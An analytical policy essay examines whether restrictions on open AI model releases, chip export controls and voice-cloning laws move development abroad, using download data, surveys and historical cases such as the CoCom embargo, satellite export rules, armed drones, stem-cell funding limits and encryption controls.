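Fewer laws deal with tools for cloning voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is the most direct. It lets people sue anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to reproduce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A file that makes a singing program sound like one famous singer plainly fits that description. Qwen3-TTS can copy the same singer but probably doesn't fit, because it also reads text aloud in many other voices. As general models improve, fewer people will need the single-purpose files that the law most clearly covers.

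The EU requires providers of AI systems, including open-source ones, to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, but it does not ban voice cloning as such. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Someone who runs a model at home can remove the marking if it comes from a separate step in the code rather than from the weights.

No comparable before-and-after count exists for voice tools. The nearest evidence is that volunteers quickly restored the parts of VibeVoice that Microsoft had withdrawn. If Tennessee sued a volunteer in another country, the suit would probably limit access no more than Microsoft's withdrawal did.

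## Whether restrictions move development to other countries

Open-model development has shifted towards China, but there is little evidence that any country's rules on publishing weights caused the shift. Many European founders tell pollsters they might leave, but few AI companies are known to have left because of an AI law. Chip controls have had a clearer effect, changing where Chinese companies get their computing power. The best evidence of what a ban on open releases might do comes from older restrictions on satellites, drones, stem cells and encryption.

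### What would prove displacement

To prove displacement, someone would have to show that more developers or investment left after the rule than would have left anyway.

Suppose country A starts requiring a licence to publish video models. Before the rule, four of its AI companies moved abroad each year, and in the year after it, ten do. In a similar country without the rule, departures rise from four to six, perhaps because foreign investors are offering more money. The rule's effect is then (10 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 4 extra departures. Economists used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study Italy's ChatGPT block.

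People more often cite market shares, which can mislead. In this invented example, companies in country A publish half of the world's open video models before the rule.

| Situation | Models a year from A | From elsewhere | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Developers of 20 models move abroad | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Developers of 20 models give up | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Nobody leaves, but foreign companies grow | 50 | 117 | 30% |

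A country's share of open model development can fall because its developers leave or because foreign developers grow. Researchers can distinguish these causes using records of individual companies, especially plans made before the restriction. A company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because blaming a law for a commercial decision can help it lobby against that law.

### Why China took the lead

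Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. The United States had no rule against publishing weights at the time. The AI Diffusion Rule had exempted open models, and the government had already dropped it. The companies that gained most, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all started in China.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China |
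| April 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3 |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| April 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3, and Meta releases Llama 4 |
| Late July 2025 | Chinese models pass American ones in total downloads |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin |

Companies can also react to rules they expect, but Governor Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047 ten months before China took the lead. Meta withheld some models from Europeans but published them for almost everyone else.

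Europe's share of new derivative models collapsed while the AI Act was coming into force, but the Act does not appear to have pushed development abroad. According to Lambert and Brand, Europe's early lead rested on two Mistral models and ended with Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3 four months before the Act entered into force and sixteen months before its duties reached model developers, and Mistral remained in Paris.

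Most of China's lead comes from Alibaba, so an explanation has to start with the company's strategy of publishing models in many sizes and earning money from its cloud business. Six of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models, each with 8 billion weights or fewer, had about as many downloads in February 2026 as six other leading developers combined.

Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in releasing open models. Hugging Face describes China's industry before DeepSeek's R1 as largely centred on closed models. Baidu released nothing on the site in 2024 but more than 100 models and other projects in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent released eight or nine times as many as the year before. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, and partly attributes shifts like Baidu's to competition from permissively licensed models.

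The turn to open models had begun before R1, though, and R1 probably sped it up. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) used Epoch AI's database and found that China had more open models than closed ones by 2023. Hugging Face's account may differ because it describes the companies' main products, while Luong's count includes every model in the database.

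Luong traces state support back further, to a 2017 plan, and lists three provinces that offered to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half. But according to a footnote, data centres there use only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Subsidies help explain why China has more than a dozen capable developers, but not why it took the lead in 2025 in particular.

Price matters most when open models compete with closed ones. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on one capability index, but Kimi cost about $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Llama's and Qwen's weights were both free, so price cannot be the main reason developers left Llama for Qwen.

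Developers began leaving Meta's models before Meta stopped publishing major ones. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month before Qwen2.5 came out, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Meta was still publishing major models for the first eight months of that decline. When it stopped, American developers lost their most popular supplier, which probably helped widen the gap, but Meta had commercial reasons for stopping and no American law required it to.

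### Have AI laws made companies leave?

*'Europtimism' clashes with 1 in 3 founders wanting out* (Dembinski, 2026) reports on a survey of 750 entrepreneurs and investors by the investment group Norrsken, where Dembinski works. One founder in three had considered moving their company out of Europe in the past year, and 15% had considered it seriously. Many blamed energy costs, and others had trouble recruiting. Their most common request was a true single market, because national rules differ, though the AI Act at least gives the whole EU one set of AI rules.

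Amazon's cloud division similarly found that nearly four in ten European start-ups would consider leaving the region to grow (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026, *Europe risks startup exodus*). An executive there said founders were reconsidering locations because they couldn't get enough funding. Neither survey was limited to AI companies, and neither reports how many had left.

Leaving the EU would not free a company from the AI Act if it kept its European users, because the Act also covers foreign providers, as Nagrath notes in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (2026). A company could still move for other reasons, such as escaping other European laws or finding cheaper electricity.

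The evidence on release plans is better. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% arrived late or not at all in the EU, and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Its data stop before the Commission could impose fines, and it did not study Chinese companies or small developers. Holding back a European launch does not move development, so these figures measure what European users missed, not whether development moved to other countries.

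Small developers are more visible on Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications there for references to the AI Act. Two people checked each match and kept 1,394, or 0.033% of the descriptions. Most were brief statements that the project complied or that users were responsible for compliance. This method can detect how publishers reacted to the Act but not how many people decided against publishing because of it, since they would have left no description to find.

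The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired both models, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. They gave up very little, because users had largely ignored these filtered versions in favour of 1.5.

Rules can also change what companies put in their products. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of developers at small European tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. Most of those who had made changes blamed data handling and safety checks.

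We don't yet know whether California's restrictions move AI development elsewhere. SB 1047 never became law, and SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, but a law as mild as SB 53 was unlikely to drive them out. GovAI compares Europe with the United States as a whole, so its data cannot show whether a state law delayed a release.

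Some companies have been leaving American jurisdiction, including the one described in Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, had predicted that sweeping American controls could lead multinational firms and universities to move research abroad, but offered no data. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Austria tried to attract leading AI laboratories. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that legal stability can make up for the computing power that American companies have at home.

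The Chinese agent company Manus is a more convincing example. It moved to Singapore in 2025, a few months after a Californian venture firm led a $75 million investment in it. American limits on investing in Chinese AI had taken effect that January, which gave Manus and its investors a reason to want the company out of China. Manus also relied on American models that their developers do not offer in China, so the investment rule was probably not the only cause. Chinese authorities were still able to block its sale to Meta after the move.

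### What chip controls did to Chinese developers

Chip controls act earlier than release rules, because a company needs chips before it has any weights to publish. The controls may be slowing Chinese developers down, as supporters say, and may also have led them to build cheap models and give them away, as critics say.

Some Chinese developers said that a chip shortage was slowing their efforts to catch up, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push*. Alibaba's Lin said that American companies were putting huge computing resources into new research, "whereas we are relatively stretched thin", according to Egypt Independent.

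According to Luong's figures, the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, while Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max that year, 33 times fewer. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, a 33-fold gap equals more than two years of growth. The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, so Chinese developers must have made up most of the difference in other ways, such as more efficient training or learning from American models' answers.

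*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues that controls need only raise costs and cause delays to work. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, which makes it hard to assemble the thousands of matching chips that a long training run needs. This is a good answer to people who treat every smuggled chip as proof of failure, but it doesn't address companies that legally rent large clusters in other countries.

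FDD also says that DeepSeek's main models relied on chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the American rules, and Washington banned its sale to China a year later. The controls were therefore weaker in their first year than after that ban.

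The H800 is also the best evidence that controls changed how Chinese companies build models. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to stay within the limits, and DeepSeek's engineers later described designing their model and its software around the slower links. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as a company that adapted to the hardware limits and still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors.

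But controls were only one reason to save computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also lists weaker Chinese chips and much less capital. Western companies use mixture-of-experts designs too, and Mistral published one before DeepSeek made them popular.

It is harder to show that controls made Chinese companies publish their weights. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers then released openly. This explains the innovations better than the decision to release them. A company with too few chips to serve its customers gains if others run its model, and Moonshot was in that position with K3. However, Moonshot and Baidu kept their main models closed for more than two years after the controls began. Alibaba has published the most popular models although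 it has its own cloud, and it stopped releasing its main video models openly when its profits fell. The success of R1 fits the timing of the companies' releases better than the controls do, and Luong leaves open whether they publish by preference or out of necessity.

Controls may also have sped up China's own chip industry. Hugging Face reports that they correlate with faster Chinese production. FDD replies that China was going to build the industry anyway, since the state's main chip fund dates from 2014, years before the controls. Neither compares the industry's growth before and after the controls, which a test for displacement requires.

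Chip controls have moved some computing out of China, though the companies and their models remain Chinese. Chinese companies have rented data centres in Southeast Asia to use chips they can't buy at home, and they would have had much less reason to do so without the controls. American officials accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, and the Commerce Department's November rule is partly a response to this kind of computing.

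Even perfect controls would have limited effect on the small models that people download most. Luong points out that small models take little computing power to adapt, and that American controls mainly target the training of large ones. In August, *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, still described computing power as scarce in China. Alibaba published another very popular small model that same month.

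### The Cold War embargo

Of the older restrictions, some cost the restricting country its customers, and others mainly gained time.

| Restriction | Did development move abroad? | Did foreign rivals grow? | Did it gain time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied technology embargo, 1949–1994 | No clear sign | Not the main effect | Probably |
| American satellite rules, 1999–2014 | Some production did | Yes | For a few years, against Chinese launches |
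| American limits on armed drones | No | Yes | Unclear |
| American stem-cell funding limits, 2001–2009 | A few researchers did | Yes, at first | Not the aim |
| American encryption controls, until 2000 | Some programming did | Yes | Yes, for ordinary software |

The usual model for chip controls is the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran it through CoCom, a committee in Paris that agreed which technologies to withhold. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for China policy, collects estimates of the embargo's effect. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, credited them with contributing to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging his own programme. Philip Hanson, an authority on how the Soviets acquired Western technology, concluded more cautiously that the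 embargo "probably" delayed their military progress.

Spies and smugglers shortened the delay. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But Soviet factories were bad at spreading the technology they acquired, so the Soviet Union fell behind for reasons that had little to do with the embargo. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is much better at absorbing foreign technology.

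CoCom's list also grew. After the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials pressed for tighter limits on personal computers, including ordinary commercial ones. Allies resented such additions and had already asked for thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which they used to make quieter submarine propellers. The company had refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Even allies who had agreed on a list undercut each other, so a government that restricts open models on its own should expect competitors to undercut it too.

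### Satellites and armed drones

In 1999 the United States began treating commercial communications satellites as munitions, after a scandal over American companies helping Chinese rocket makers. Manufacturers then needed State Department approval to export satellites, and often to hold technical talks with foreign customers. The American share of the market fell from an estimated 63% to 83% before the change to about 25% to 50% in the following years, with the estimates varying by whether they count satellites, revenue or exports.

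The French manufacturer Alcatel developed a satellite without controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2005. This looks like displacement, because a European company invested in a product whose main selling point was that it avoided the American controls. The size of the effect is uncertain, because customers worldwide ordered only about twenty large satellites a year, so a few contracts could change market shares a lot. The telecoms crash and the merger of European manufacturers also happened at about the same time. In a survey by the Commerce Department, American companies put their lost sales at roughly $600 million a year from 2003 to 2006, though they had an interest in reporting a high figure.

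The rule did hurt its target for a while, since Chinese rockets launched almost no foreign communications satellites for about six years. Washington could also pursue the French product through its suppliers. The manufacturer stopped advertising it as free of American controls in 2013, after some parts turned out to be controlled. An open model built from scratch abroad has no American parts to trace in this way.

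Drones are a closer parallel to the present situation with open models. Under an international arrangement on missile technology, the United States by default refused to export drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and it sold armed drones to very few allies. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought them from China. Autocracies became much more likely to have armed drones once China began to export them.

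Turkey, which could not buy armed American drones, developed the smaller Bayraktar TB2 and has sold it to more than 30 countries. The American limits led buyers to substitute foreign drones, but American manufacturers did not move to China or Turkey. Foreign sales made the Chinese and Turkish industries larger, although both countries also wanted drones for their own forces and would probably have built some without the limits.

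### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money. The American share of papers in the field fell from about a third in 2002 to a quarter in 2004, but that could mean foreign research was growing faster.

The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern tested this in 2012 with a difference-in-differences design. They compared citations to the founding stem-cell papers with citations to comparable breakthroughs that the policy did not affect, in the United States and abroad. American research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. California voters also approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in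 2004.

A few researchers did leave, such as Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001. But most stayed and found other money or collaborators, so a short-term fall was a poor predictor of the long-term effect. The policy only withheld public money, which leading AI companies hardly depend on, so it is more like a government refusing to buy a model than banning its publication.

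### Encryption

The encryption controls that Daniel Bernstein fought restricted software that anyone could copy, much like model weights. For years, American companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found a key in eight days by trying them on idle workstations. Browser makers sold 128-bit versions in the United States and weaker ones abroad.

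In 1999 researchers at George Washington University looked for foreign alternatives to American encryption products and found 805 products from 35 countries. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) cites this as proof that the controls had done nothing to reduce availability and had put American companies at a disadvantage. The count shows that a determined user had plenty of choice, but not how many people used those products or how many would have existed without the controls. Most foreigners who used an American browser had weak encryption until the rules changed in 2000, so the controls did delay strong encryption for people who used whatever came with their computer.

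Some work moved because of US export controls on encryption. The American company RSA set up an Australian subsidiary around two programmers there and sold strong encryption from it. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada, had its encryption code written outside the United States so that it could be distributed everywhere. RSA's headquarters did not move, so a list of company headquarters would not have shown that the programming was done abroad.

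Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey 16 years after the controls ended. They asked readers of a security blog for products, checked other lists and assigned each product to a country. They found 865 products, 546 of them foreign and 304 American, and could not place the other 15. The United States had kept its lead despite the controls, at least by number of products, and was far ahead of Germany, which came second with 112. The two surveys used different methods and neither was complete, so the fall in foreign products from 805 to 546 doesn't show that work returned to the United States.

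Encryption projects could move easily. The company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a program for encrypting disks, gave it up that year, successors based on its code continued in France, Germany and Tanzania. A small team could also move the development of a tiny speech model like Kokoro. Moving the development of a model like Kimi K3 would take thousands of chips and a company able to pay for them, and few countries could offer either.
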